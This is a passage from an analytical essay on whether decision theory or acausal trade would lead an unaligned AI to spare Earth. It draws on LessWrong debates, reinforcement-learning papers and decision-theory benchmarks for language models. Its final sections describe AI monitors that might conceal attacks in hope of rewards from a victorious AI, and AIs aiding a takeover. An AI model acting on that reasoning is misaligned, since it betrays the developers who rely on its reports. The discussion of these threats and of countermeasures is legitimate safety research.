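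Demski makes the narrower claim that a UDT agent gets the highest expected value, as judged by its own prior, in a single-player game where everything else is chance or mechanical predictors. This sense of "best" is clear, but it doesn't cover games between several agents, and it depends on the quality of the prior. A paperclip maximiser whose prior gave almost no weight to worlds in which anyone rewards mercy would meet this standard by turning Earth into paperclips.

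## Whether an AI would adopt such a theory by reflection or self-modification

Suppose the paperclip maximiser starts out as a CDT agent. It gives no weight to what distant civilisations predict, so it turns Earth into paperclips unless it has some other reason not to. But it may not remain a CDT agent, because if it can rewrite its own code, it has reasons by CDT's own standards to become a different kind of agent. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, which is otherwise critical of UDT, assumes that sufficiently powerful agents would change themselves to act much like UDT agents, "but only for future decisions".

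### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert when a driver stops. You have no cash with you, so he offers to take you to town if you will pay him $1,000 there. He reads faces well and will drive on if he expects you not to pay, but once you are in town, nothing forces you to.

Say that the ride is worth $1,000,000 to you and that the driver judges people correctly with probability *a*. The expected values, as you lie in the desert, are:

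- if you are someone who would pay: *a* × $999,000
- if you are someone who would not: (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000

If the driver's accuracy, *a*, is above about 50.03%, it is better to be someone who would pay. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $989,010 for someone who would pay and $10,000 for someone who wouldn't. A CDT agent that reaches town still keeps its money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps its money, because it already knows it was rescued and paying would only be evidence that it has less money. The driver therefore leaves most CDT and EDT agents in the desert and rescues most FDT and UDT agents, because they would pay.

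In Newcomb's problem the predictor has finished its work before you choose. The driver hasn't yet made up his mind, so whatever you do to yourself in the desert can change what he sees in your face. A CDT agent in the desert would happily accept a device that forced it to pay later, at any cost up to about $979,000. For an AI, that device could be a change to its own code. The argument that a capable AI would abandon CDT has five premises:

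1. The AI expects to deal with others who will predict its behaviour and treat it accordingly.
2. It can see that it would do better in those dealings if it already had a disposition to keep its word, take one box or cooperate with its copies.
3. It can rewrite its code so as to acquire this disposition and not easily lose it.
4. The others will base their predictions on the rewritten code, or on something that the rewritten code affects.
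5. The rewrite costs less than it brings in.

If all five are true, a CDT agent rewrites itself, because that act has the best effects. Writers on LessWrong call the result "Son of CDT". Philosophers who defend CDT can accept this argument, just as MacAskill accepts that it may be right to become the sort of person who cooperates.

The third premise is doubtful for a young AI. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* expects that an agent which can edit its own code without understanding it well will usually just damage itself. Good modifications may also be hard to find. Nor do the premises show that the AI must adopt a new decision theory, because it could bind itself in other ways. In a discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a page of brief posts by an AI safety researcher, one commenter imagined a driver who asks only for an 80% chance of payment. The hitchhiker could raise his chances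 of getting a ride by coming to care more about keeping promises, which would change his values but not his decision theory. Another commenter preferred not to change, though he expected the driver to leave him in the desert. He thought this would be bad for him but wouldn't count against his view of rational choice.

### Two predictors, one on each side of the rewrite

Suppose the maximiser rewrites itself at noon. A morning predictor scans its code at 11 a.m., and an afternoon predictor scans it at 1 p.m. That evening, each offers it a separate Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, which it can spend on paperclips. Both predictors are right 99% of the time. The morning predictor is this accurate even about AIs that rewrite themselves after the scan, because it can work out from the earlier code what such an AI will turn itself into.

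At noon the maximiser decides how its successor will behave in each problem. The morning predictor has already filled its opaque box or left it empty. Let *m* be the maximiser's probability that this box is full. As a CDT agent, the maximiser uses the same *m* for every rewrite it considers, because no rewrite can change what is in the morning box. The afternoon predictor will look at the new code, so the rewrite does affect what that predictor puts in its box.

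| Successor's choice with the morning predictor | Successor's choice with the afternoon predictor | Value of the rewrite to a CDT agent at noon |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000*m* + $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000*m* + $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000*m* + $991,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000,000*m* + $12,000 |

Whatever *m* is, the best successor takes both boxes from the morning predictor and one box from the afternoon predictor. The morning predictor very probably foresaw this and left its box empty. If the maximiser realises this, it sets *m* at about 0.01 and expects $1,001,000 in total. An agent that had always been inclined to take one box would average $1,980,000 from the same two predictors. The maximiser can calculate this too, but becoming such an agent at noon would be too late to change what is in the morning box.

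The successor treats copies of itself in the same way. It cooperates with copies it makes after noon, since they inherit its new code, and defects against a copy that somebody took at 11. Its choice depends on how the predictor got its information, regardless of when the predictor used it. If someone reads an 11 o'clock backup at 3 o'clock, the rewrite has no effect on what they learn.

A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon can never receive a signal from the maximiser, so nothing the maximiser does to its own code, at noon or at any other time, can causally affect that civilisation's predictions. For a CDT agent, the paperclips the civilisation offers are therefore like the money in the morning box, because the rewrite can't cause it to get either. A policy of sparing Earth for that civilisation's sake gives up a planet and causes nothing in return, however generous the offer. The same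 is true of humans who solved alignment in another branch of the universe, if the branches split before the rewrite.

So a CDT agent that modifies itself becomes an AI that keeps its bargains with anyone who will inspect it. It might look very much like an FDT agent to them, but it does not trade with distant agents and still takes Earth. A hurried AI might install FDT as a simple approximation to the policy it wants and end up trading with distant agents by accident. That would be a careless mistake for a maximiser, because without an exception for distant agents it could lose a planet.

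In Matolcsi's scheme from *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the operators of a simulation wait for the AI to rewrite itself, then check the new code before rewarding it. They resemble the afternoon predictor to a CDT agent that might be inside the simulation, so the agent can have an ordinary causal reason to bind itself to sparing Earth. Even the morning predictor could give the agent such a reason if the predictor made its prediction by running the 11 o'clock code forward past noon, because the agent doing the rewriting might be the one in the predictor's computer.

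### What an EDT agent would bind itself to

An EDT agent at noon treats the two predictors alike. Binding its successor to take one box from the morning predictor is evidence that the predictor foresaw this and put money in that box, even though the binding doesn't cause the money to be there. The expected payoff conditional on taking one box in both problems is therefore $1,980,000, compared with $1,001,000 for the policy the CDT agent chooses.

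An AI that uses EDT has a reason to bind itself, rather than just continue using EDT, because it expects to learn things. At noon, before it looks in the morning box, it would prefer to be an agent that takes one box even after seeing the million.

The same reasoning can lead an EDT maximiser to commit to trade. Suppose that at noon it assigns a probability of 0.2 to the existence of a distant civilisation that will give ten planets in trade, and thinks that such predictions are right 90% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, sparing Earth raises the number of planets it expects to receive by 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and it gives up one. It therefore binds itself to spare Earth, and its successor will spare Earth even after working out an hour later that the civilisation doesn't exist. If a discovery in cosmology had lowered the probability to 0.1 before noon, the expected gain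 would have been only 0.8 planets, and the maximiser would not have made the commitment.

An EDT agent thus protects only the correlations that it still believes in when it binds itself. Its successor acts like a UDT agent whose prior is the EDT agent's beliefs at that moment, including everything it had learned by then. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* illustrates this limit with a variant of counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor offers you $10 on tails and gives you $1,000 on heads only if you would have refused the $10. Before the toss, you would want to become someone who refuses. If you had already seen tails when you first heard of the arrangement, you would have no such reason, and taking the $10 seems best. Someone who refused even then might also have to pay a predictor who demanded $10 on tails and kept coming back for another $10 over the same toss.

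The table shows how CDT and EDT agents behave after binding themselves at noon, compared with an agent that has used UDT from the start. As before, it assumes the rewards are large enough.

| | CDT agent, after binding itself | EDT agent, after binding itself | UDT agent from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor who scanned before noon, contents of the box unknown at noon | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
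| Predictor who scans after noon | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin seen before noon | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin tossed and prediction made after noon | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Trade with a distant civilisation | Destroys Earth | Spares Earth if the trade looked good at noon | Spares Earth if the trade looks good by its prior |
| Simulation whose operators check the new code | Spares Earth if this seemed likely enough at noon | Spares Earth if this seemed likely enough at noon | Spares Earth if this is likely enough by its prior |

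### Whether reflection would take it further back

Defenders of UDT think these results count against CDT and EDT. An agent is reflectively consistent if, on reflection, it would not want to replace its own way of deciding. CDT and EDT agents are not reflectively consistent, since they would rewrite themselves at the first good opportunity. A UDT agent is, because it already acts on every commitment it would have wanted to make and so has nothing to gain from binding itself. If agents want to stop updating as soon as they can, there seems to be little point in building them to update.

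The policy an AI adopts by rewriting itself also depends on when it happens to do so. An EDT maximiser that rewrites itself on Monday might spare Earth, but if it waited until Tuesday and read some cosmology first, it would destroy Earth, even though its goal hadn't changed. On reflection, it might decide that the timing shouldn't matter and choose its policy using the beliefs it had before it learned anything.

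Dai raised a similar possibility in a 2024 exchange with DiGiovanni, in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. DiGiovanni's essay defends revising one's beliefs on learning who or where one is. Dai pointed out that people often expect their future selves to act against their present preferences, either because those selves will have updated on new information or because they will have "indexical values", such as caring about one's own happiness in particular. People would then have reason to become updateless and give up such values if they could, and most agents in the universe at any moment would probably be descendants of agents that had done so. Dai found it strange that updating could be philosophically correct if almost nobody did it.

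DiGiovanni replied that agents should become updateless relative to the beliefs they have when they make the change. Most later agents would be updateless because their predecessors had bound them, and he has no such predecessor. Dai then imagined DiGiovanni resolving to become updateless relative to his 2024 beliefs once he had solved the relevant philosophical problems. When that day came, he might reflect that at fifteen he would have made the same resolution about his beliefs at that age, had he known about updatelessness, and he might see no reason not to correct the oversight by acting as if he had. DiGiovanni answered that this was an oversight only from the viewpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which he doesn't share. He also doubted that a person could regain earlier opportunities to cooperate by returning to earlier beliefs. By then, he and the agents who had once been in a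 similar position would have learned different things, so their decisions might no longer be closely correlated.

Dai agreed that binding yourself relative to your current beliefs would be the obvious choice for an agent that ran a decision theory, but he thinks it is less obvious for people, whose conscious minds run on ideas and sometimes on philosophy. An AI that applied EDT mechanically would therefore go no further back than its beliefs at noon. One that changed its mind in response to arguments, as people do, might go further back, but it is hard to say which arguments would persuade it.

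In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai himself is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track, and he lists seven major problems that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved. One is that UDT has no place for indexical values, which is a bigger problem for humans than for a paperclip maximiser.

Dai and DiGiovanni also disagree about what an agent is. Dai tends to treat an agent as an algorithm. An AI that knows its own source code could in principle define the consequences of an act as whatever follows logically from its code producing that act, and Dai doesn't see how to define them as exactly for a physical object. DiGiovanni thinks that algorithms are abstractions we use to describe physical things, and that "decision" may just be a vague concept. An algorithm can run in many possible worlds, so an AI that identified itself with its algorithm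 might naturally care how its policy did across all of them, while one that identified itself with a particular machine would have less reason to. Dai is somewhat suspicious of his own approach because he doesn't know how to apply it to humans, who can't read their own source code.

### Whether rational agents must be consistent over time

The case for UDT relies on the idea that an agent's choices at different times should fit together into a plan that it would have endorsed at the start. DiGiovanni rejects this idea in *Against dynamic consistency*. He follows the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argued in 2015 for "time-slice rationality", the view that you today and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers. They mostly share the same values but have different evidence, and each should do what is best by its own evidence. On this view, you may have excellent reason to bind your later self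 if you can, but merely intending that your later self will pay the driver does not bind it, and it has no obligation to carry out your plan.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why a hitchhiker who would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay the driver doesn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother doesn't burn $5 when she finds you safe in town and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she do it. She cares about your survival as much as you do, but burning the money wouldn't help you survive. DiGiovanni thinks you are in the same position as her once you reach town.

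DiGiovanni accepts that convincing yourself of updatelessness ahead of time could be useful if it would bind you. But he points out that some agents never had an earlier self who was ignorant of the relevant facts and could have gained from binding its later self. This seems to apply to the maximiser in the tails world of the previous section, where humans failed at alignment. If it has known since it began to reason that its makers failed, no earlier version of it had an interest in paying humans in the world where they succeeded.

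Many philosophers share DiGiovanni's doubts, at least about beliefs. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that most philosophers don't seem to accept any norms of rationality that connect one time with another. He does accept some, and argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that agents whose evidence gets worse should keep the beliefs that their better evidence supported, partly because they would otherwise be open to a series of bets that guaranteed a loss. But this doesn't support UDT, since an agent that holds on to its best evidence is doing almost the opposite of choosing a policy as if it had no evidence.

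Schwarz thinks a series of rational acts can add up to a bad plan. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he discusses an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take it alone. The transparent box beside it is empty. After choosing, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, you take only the opaque box and then bet that the predictor was right, which should bring you $125. You do so even though you know that, given the same prediction, you would have made $175 by taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong. Schwarz sees nothing irrational here, because at each step you control only the choice in front of you.

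An AI that could rewrite itself would control both choices at once. According to Schwarz's analysis, a CDT agent choosing among the four plans can't settle on any of them. The only stable state is indecision, which is worth $75 on average. The power to bind itself would apparently cost the agent $50, because binding itself after the prediction gains it nothing and it is tempted to exploit that prediction.

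There is also a practical reason to doubt that an AI in control of a planet would have been updateless from the start. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that an agent which fixes its policy before learning about its surroundings would probably lose out to agents that learn first. Such an agent gives up value in our universe to benefit possible universes that its designers already know are not their own. The essay would regard this "tax" as an alignment failure even in an agent powerful enough to succeed anyway. With an unaligned maximiser, the tax might benefit us, since it might consist of leaving us Earth when the maximiser would otherwise leave us nothing. But if the essay is right about which agents come to power, the maximiser would probably have learned a good deal before it committed to a policy.

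### What counts as winning

An AI might try to avoid these disputes by adopting whichever theory performs best, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT. But CDT, EDT and UDT agents measure performance differently. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent compares the average payoffs of one-boxers and two-boxers and concludes that one-boxers do better. A CDT agent compares what each agent received with what that agent would have received from the same boxes by choosing differently, and concludes that two-boxers do better. A UDT agent also counts results in situations that never arise.

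Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that no precise definition of winning gives us much guidance on how to form beliefs or make decisions. A commenter applied the point to decision theories, arguing that you can't use winning to choose between them because you must already have settled on one to define winning precisely. He credited this observation to the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, whom the essay also cites.

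Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that agents with very different priors can pass a more neutral test, such as avoiding any strategy that is certain to do worse than another. The test requires agents to act as though they had some set of probabilities and goals, but does not specify which. Past success is no better as a test, because the agent needs a reason to expect the same mechanisms to operate in the new case. Theorems about learning from experience assume that the agent observes its results and can keep trying. A maximiser that met many predictors might learn that one-boxers tend to leave with more money. But it decides only once whether to destroy Earth, and it will never see whether a civilisation beyond the horizon has kept its side of a deal.

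One reader doubted that anybody believes avoiding bad strategies is enough to settle how to act. Another defended a narrower use of winning in Newcomb's problem, arguing that an algorithm's behavior can affect whether it gets into a situation at all, and that we miss this if we treat the situation as given and compare only the options within it. The driver, for example, leaves non-payers in the desert. But a CDT agent can agree and use this as a reason to bind itself before the driver arrives. The reader's point supports a wider change only if the agent already accepts that it should judge its choices from a standpoint outside its situation.

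Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that agents must also rely on principles they find compelling in themselves, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. If so, two maximisers with the same goal and evidence could start from different principles and still disagree about Earth, however long they reflected.

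## What training produces and what current models show

Training gives current AI systems their starting point for reflecting on how to decide. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. They don't write a decision theory into it at either stage. If the paperclip maximiser were trained this way, it would decide using a mix of habits that had scored well and ideas absorbed from people's writing.

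### Learning from a predictor

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens to a simple kind of learner when its surroundings contain a predictor. In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the situation and the act. Their model, a Newcomblike decision process, also allows rewards to depend directly on the learner's policy, including the probability with which it picks each act. They give the example of a self-driving car that normally drives cautiously. On any one day, other drivers don't know whether it is experimenting with a more aggressive style, so they treat it the same either way. But if they learn that cars of its type rarely take risks, they may start cutting in front of it.

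The learner keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each act. It usually picks the act with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the learner's probability of taking only the opaque box, here called *b*, but doesn't know which act the learner will draw this time. It fills the opaque box with probability *b*. The average rewards are:

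- taking one box: 10*b*
- taking both boxes: 5 + 10*b*
- following the policy as a whole: 5 + 5*b*

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 points a round. But a learner following this policy earns 15 whenever it tries taking both, so its estimate for two-boxing rises and it starts to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 points higher. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5 points a round.

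Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act it prescribes is among the best available, given that the learner follows that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, because taking both would earn 15 points instead of 10. Always taking both passes, because taking one would earn nothing instead of 5. They prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the learner eventually almost always picks the act it rates highest. A learner that stopped experimenting early could keep taking one box, because it would never discover that taking both earns 15.

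In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one he predicts you will choose. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always gives nearly all the probability to the option it currently rates highest can't do this, so it never converges.

The result also applies to games against copies. If a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair is in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratifiable policy is to defect. Copies can settle on a worse outcome even when they want the same thing. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, two players get 2 points each if both choose *a*, 1 point each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ.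 Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because a player who tries *a* alone earns nothing.

### Whether the predictor foresees the experiment

The learner in Newcomb's problem ends up taking both boxes because the predictor doesn't foresee its individual experiments. When the learner two-boxes at random, the opaque box is as likely to be full as before, so the learner finds that its act doesn't affect the contents. The random draw breaks the correlation between act and prediction that an EDT agent relies on.

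Suppose instead that the predictor foresees each choice, random draws included, with accuracy *a*. One-boxing then earns 10*a* and two-boxing earns 5 + 10(1 − *a*), so the same learner learns to take one box if *a* is above 75%. Bell and colleagues point out that one can treat this version as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They think their own version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing the result of a particular draw. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), tested basic learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and they learned to maximise expected utility.

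Reinforcement learning doesn't inherently favour CDT or EDT. In these examples, learners come to act like EDT agents if predictors track their individual choices, and like CDT agents if predictors track only their general tendencies. The learning method also matters. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of to acts, converge on whatever has the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the failures that Bell and colleagues found as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the least favourable one.

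Developers generally use policy-gradient methods on language models, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly. Bell and colleagues did not analyse these methods, but the same difficulty seems to arise with them. In the game above, the update compares sampled one-boxing with sampled two-boxing, while the predictor responds to the same policy in both cases. Two-boxing scores 5 points higher, so the update makes it more likely.

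One common training method has a model attempt the same prompt several times and reinforces each attempt according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Suppose a developer used this method on the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with the payoffs given earlier. The model makes eight attempts, and each is scored by its average result against the other seven. If six cooperate and two defect, the cooperators average about $714,000 each and the defectors about $858,000. Training would then make defection more common, and if this continued until every attempt defected, each would earn $1,000. If the developer instead paired each attempt with an exact duplicate of itself, cooperating would earn $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so training would make cooperation more common. A small change in scoring could therefore determine which theory training pushes a model towards.

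A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon takes no part in training and never provides a reward, so no update rewards or penalises the maximiser for considering what that civilisation predicts. Whether the maximiser would spare Earth because of that civilisation depends on how habits it formed while dealing with nearby predictors and copies carry over to a case unlike any it has met.

### Learners that predict themselves

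*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that would cooperate with its copy. The paper starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it is predicting. The paper's agent instead considers hypotheses about a whole universe that includes itself, so it has to predict its own actions too. Its actions then become evidence about other agents that may work the same way.

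For example, suppose such an agent faces its copy in the prisoner's dilemma and has two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, agents of its kind cooperate 90% of the time, and under the other they cooperate 10% of the time. If it supposes that it will cooperate, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and the chance that its copy cooperates becomes 82%. If it supposes that it will defect, the chance that its copy cooperates becomes 18%. Cooperating has an expected value of $820,000 and defecting $181,000, so it cooperates, as EDT recommends.

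Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents converge on approximately what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will always expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings. This is because universes containing similar agents take less information to describe, since one description can cover many agents.

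This gives a maximiser some reason, possibly a very weak one, to think that distant reasoners resemble it, even before it has observed any. By the earlier trade formula, even a maximiser that was certain a distant civilisation existed and would give ten planets in return would need to think its predictions more than 55% accurate. The theorem doesn't show that the similarity would be anywhere near great enough to support that accuracy.

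The agent's cooperation can also rest on beliefs it never tests. An agent that always cooperates doesn't find out what its copy would have done had it defected. Bell and colleagues' learner does try defecting, and finds that it works better. Self-knowledge can also lead an agent to defect. Once the agent in the example is sure that its kind cooperates 90% of the time, it learns nothing more about its copy from its own choice, and it does better to defect.

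Current language models have something in common with both kinds of learner. They begin as predictors of text, and when they produce text, the same network predicts the world and generates the model's own next step. Meulemans and colleagues therefore suggest their agent as a theoretical model of such systems. But they also point out that developers typically use the predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked in the past. Their ideal agent is also far beyond what a real computer could run exactly.

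In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) suggest measuring how well actual learners handle being part of the world. They would run an agent through many environments that simulate it and respond to what the simulated version does. They argue that an agent could do well on average only by reflecting on itself. Such a test would measure a skill the maximiser needs in Matolcsi's scheme, where rewards also depend on what a simulated AI does.

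### What language models say

In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of decision-theory questions for language models. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal study from early 2026, reports that they found models that were better at reasoning about decision theory were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing also correlated with general ability, as measured by the MMLU exam and by Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. The correlation doesn't show that ability causes one-boxing. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, which may partly explain why the models agree.

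Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the question set, now called DTBench, contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no agreed answers.

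*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces a capability question about a woman who is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, she has a good reason to wear one, because she would take both boxes if she saw the million, and a good predictor would know that. An attitude question asks what to do when two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma and one chooses first, without the other seeing its choice.

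Models now answer almost all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Such a model can work out what each theory recommends, so if a more advanced AI doesn't follow EDT or FDT, it is unlikely to be because it fails to understand the theory. Choosing between the theories takes a different skill, and models are less good at it. Cooper and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and at Anthropic, give most of the weight in their index to judging arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI risk. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 overall, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

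*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) took one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 39% chose both boxes and fewer chose one. When the study reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

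The study suggests that models that kept taking one box were reasoning from principle, while those that switched had only been calculating expected value. This seems to misread the theories. With a 99% accurate predictor, the conditional expectations are about $991 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both, so an EDT or FDT agent would take both. One-boxing has the higher expectation only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched. Grok reached roughly the same figures and still took one box, which none of the theories in this dispute recommends at that accuracy. It may have learned that one-boxing is the answer to Newcomb's problem and given that answer without applying the reasoning behind it.

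The study also included the smoking lesion problem. Every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its choice. Together with the one-boxing, this fits FDT, but it also fits an EDT agent that uses the tickle defence, or a model that repeats the most common answer to each puzzle separately. The study used only a few conversations per model, two of them through an account that might have stored the user's preferences, and the word "personal" may have affected the answers.

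People's judgements could also have shaped the models' views. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that tries to maximise a score, which an overseer assigns by calculating the expected value of the agent's actions. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to seek a high score and the one the overseer uses to assign the score. A CDT agent could learn to recommend one-boxing because its overseer rated that answer highly. It would still be acting on CDT, since giving the answer causes the high score.

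### What they do

A model that endorses one-boxing in the abstract may still not act accordingly. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post on the system card of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, includes a more practical question. A user asks an assistant whether it has any concerns about her machine learning program, and the assistant notices that the program will train an AI to behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The post labels this the "CDT" answer but adds that the question clearly tests other things too. A model might prefer EDT and still think that a programmer with an ordinary task doesn't need the warning.

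Games between models provide more direct evidence of behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that a signal of another agent's similarity can lead a model to cooperate with it. One of its measures of similarity is how often two agents give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, on which random agents would agree about 34% of the time. The correlation route would require roughly this kind of cooperation, with each AI treating its similarity to the other as a reason to cooperate. But a model could also cooperate with similar agents because it was trained on a great deal of text about people, who tend to favour those who resemble them.

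The model has little to lose in either case. When someone asks a chatbot about boxes of money, it gets no money. If it has any goal, it is probably to give an answer the questioner will approve of, and it gives up nothing by favouring cooperation. The maximiser has to give up a planet it wants for a reward it may never receive. A model's record on small problems would be better evidence if its stated theories also predicted its choices when following those theories lowered its score.

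Even that record might not carry over to a system able to take over a planet. Such a system would probably have had far more reinforcement learning, perhaps alongside many copies of itself, and the details of this training could push it towards either theory, as in the examples above. It could also reflect on its own reasoning and change it. We also wouldn't learn much about its attitude to distant agents from questions that only contrast EDT with CDT, since an FDT agent may ignore a civilisation that only knows statistics about AIs.

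### An AI that wants reward

The maximiser wants paperclips, but training might instead produce an AI that wants to do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a reward-seeker as an AI that chooses whatever leads to high reward on the current episode (the set of actions that share one reward). Reward-seekers are part of a broader family it calls fitness-seekers, which want reward or something close to it, such as more reinforcement for a single action or being the AI the developers deploy.

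Distant parties could use rewards to influence a reward-seeker. Redwood Research set out this possibility at length in February 2026, and its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* summarises it. Whoever ends up in power, human or AI, may want to have influenced earlier AIs. They could use the stored record of what an AI did to reward it for having helped. They could also simulate the AI's situation and reward the simulated copy, which Bostrom calls anthropic capture. Redwood expects them to devote at least some resources to this because it would take so few.

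A CDT agent can respond to the stored record as well as to a possible simulation, because helping now causes the later payer to find evidence of the help and reward it. The payer's motive still needs explaining, since by the time it is in power it already has the help it wanted, much as the hitchhiker already has his ride. *Fitness-Seekers* notes that reinforcement learning in theory selects for CDT agents, which wouldn't pay in the hitchhiker's position, but that paying would be so cheap that even slight regard for the helpers might be enough.

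An AI that wants reward has less to lose by sparing Earth than the maximiser does. In the formula given earlier, the maximiser gives up *C*, a planet's worth of paperclips, when it spares Earth. A reward-seeker may have no use for the planet, in which case *C* is close to zero and even a very small probability *p* of being in a simulation that rewards this choice is enough to make sparing Earth worthwhile.

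Some reward-seekers might even disregard *q*, the probability that they are in base reality. *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI that always acts as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. Training could favour such an AI because it never reduces its effort in the mistaken belief that nobody is scoring it. If it finds overwhelming evidence that its developers are no longer scoring its work, it still looks for the most likely way that someone might be. The most likely scorer could then be a distant simulator, even if the odds of that are a million to one. But training may favour this behaviour only weakly, since an AI might never see evidence that strong during training and so never learn how to respond to it.

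There are also good reasons to expect reward-seekers to ignore rewards offered by distant parties. Training has only ever rewarded them for fairly immediate results, so they may not care what happens years later. Considering distant rewards has also never raised their scores. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reasoning that training never uses may gradually disappear, though it makes this point about long-term scheming. An AI might also not count what a stranger offers as reward. If it wants the number that its developers' training software will use, a message of approval from a future civilisation is worth nothing to it. Redwood calls it plausible but quite uncertain that reward-seekers would respond to distant rewards.

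Even an AI that did respond to acausal reasons might not spare anyone. A reward-seeker that expected its developers to lose control might help whoever it expected to replace them. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a suggestion by Carlsmith that even a short-sighted AI might believe that a later AI that had taken over was simulating it to reward it for helping with the takeover. An AI that monitors other AIs for its developers might likewise let an attack through because it expected the attacker to win and reward it afterwards.

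Suppose a monitor that has detected an attack gives a 1% chance that its developers will score this decision and a 0.1% chance that a victorious AI will reward it for keeping quiet. Reporting the attack is better unless the AI's reward is more than ten times as large as the developers'. The developers have the advantage because they are nearer and better known to the monitor, and that advantage would shrink if the monitor thought they were about to lose.

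Redwood suggests several ways to keep it large. Developers could delete monitors' records so that nobody could later reward those decisions, though simulation would remain possible. They could watch a model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering outside incentives. They could also train several copies in situations that look identical, with different people deciding the rewards for each, and deploy only the copy the developers had rewarded. A model that knew this would have reason to expect any reward in deployment to come from the developers. These measures would also make a hostile AI less likely to spare humanity if distant simulators were its only reason to do so.

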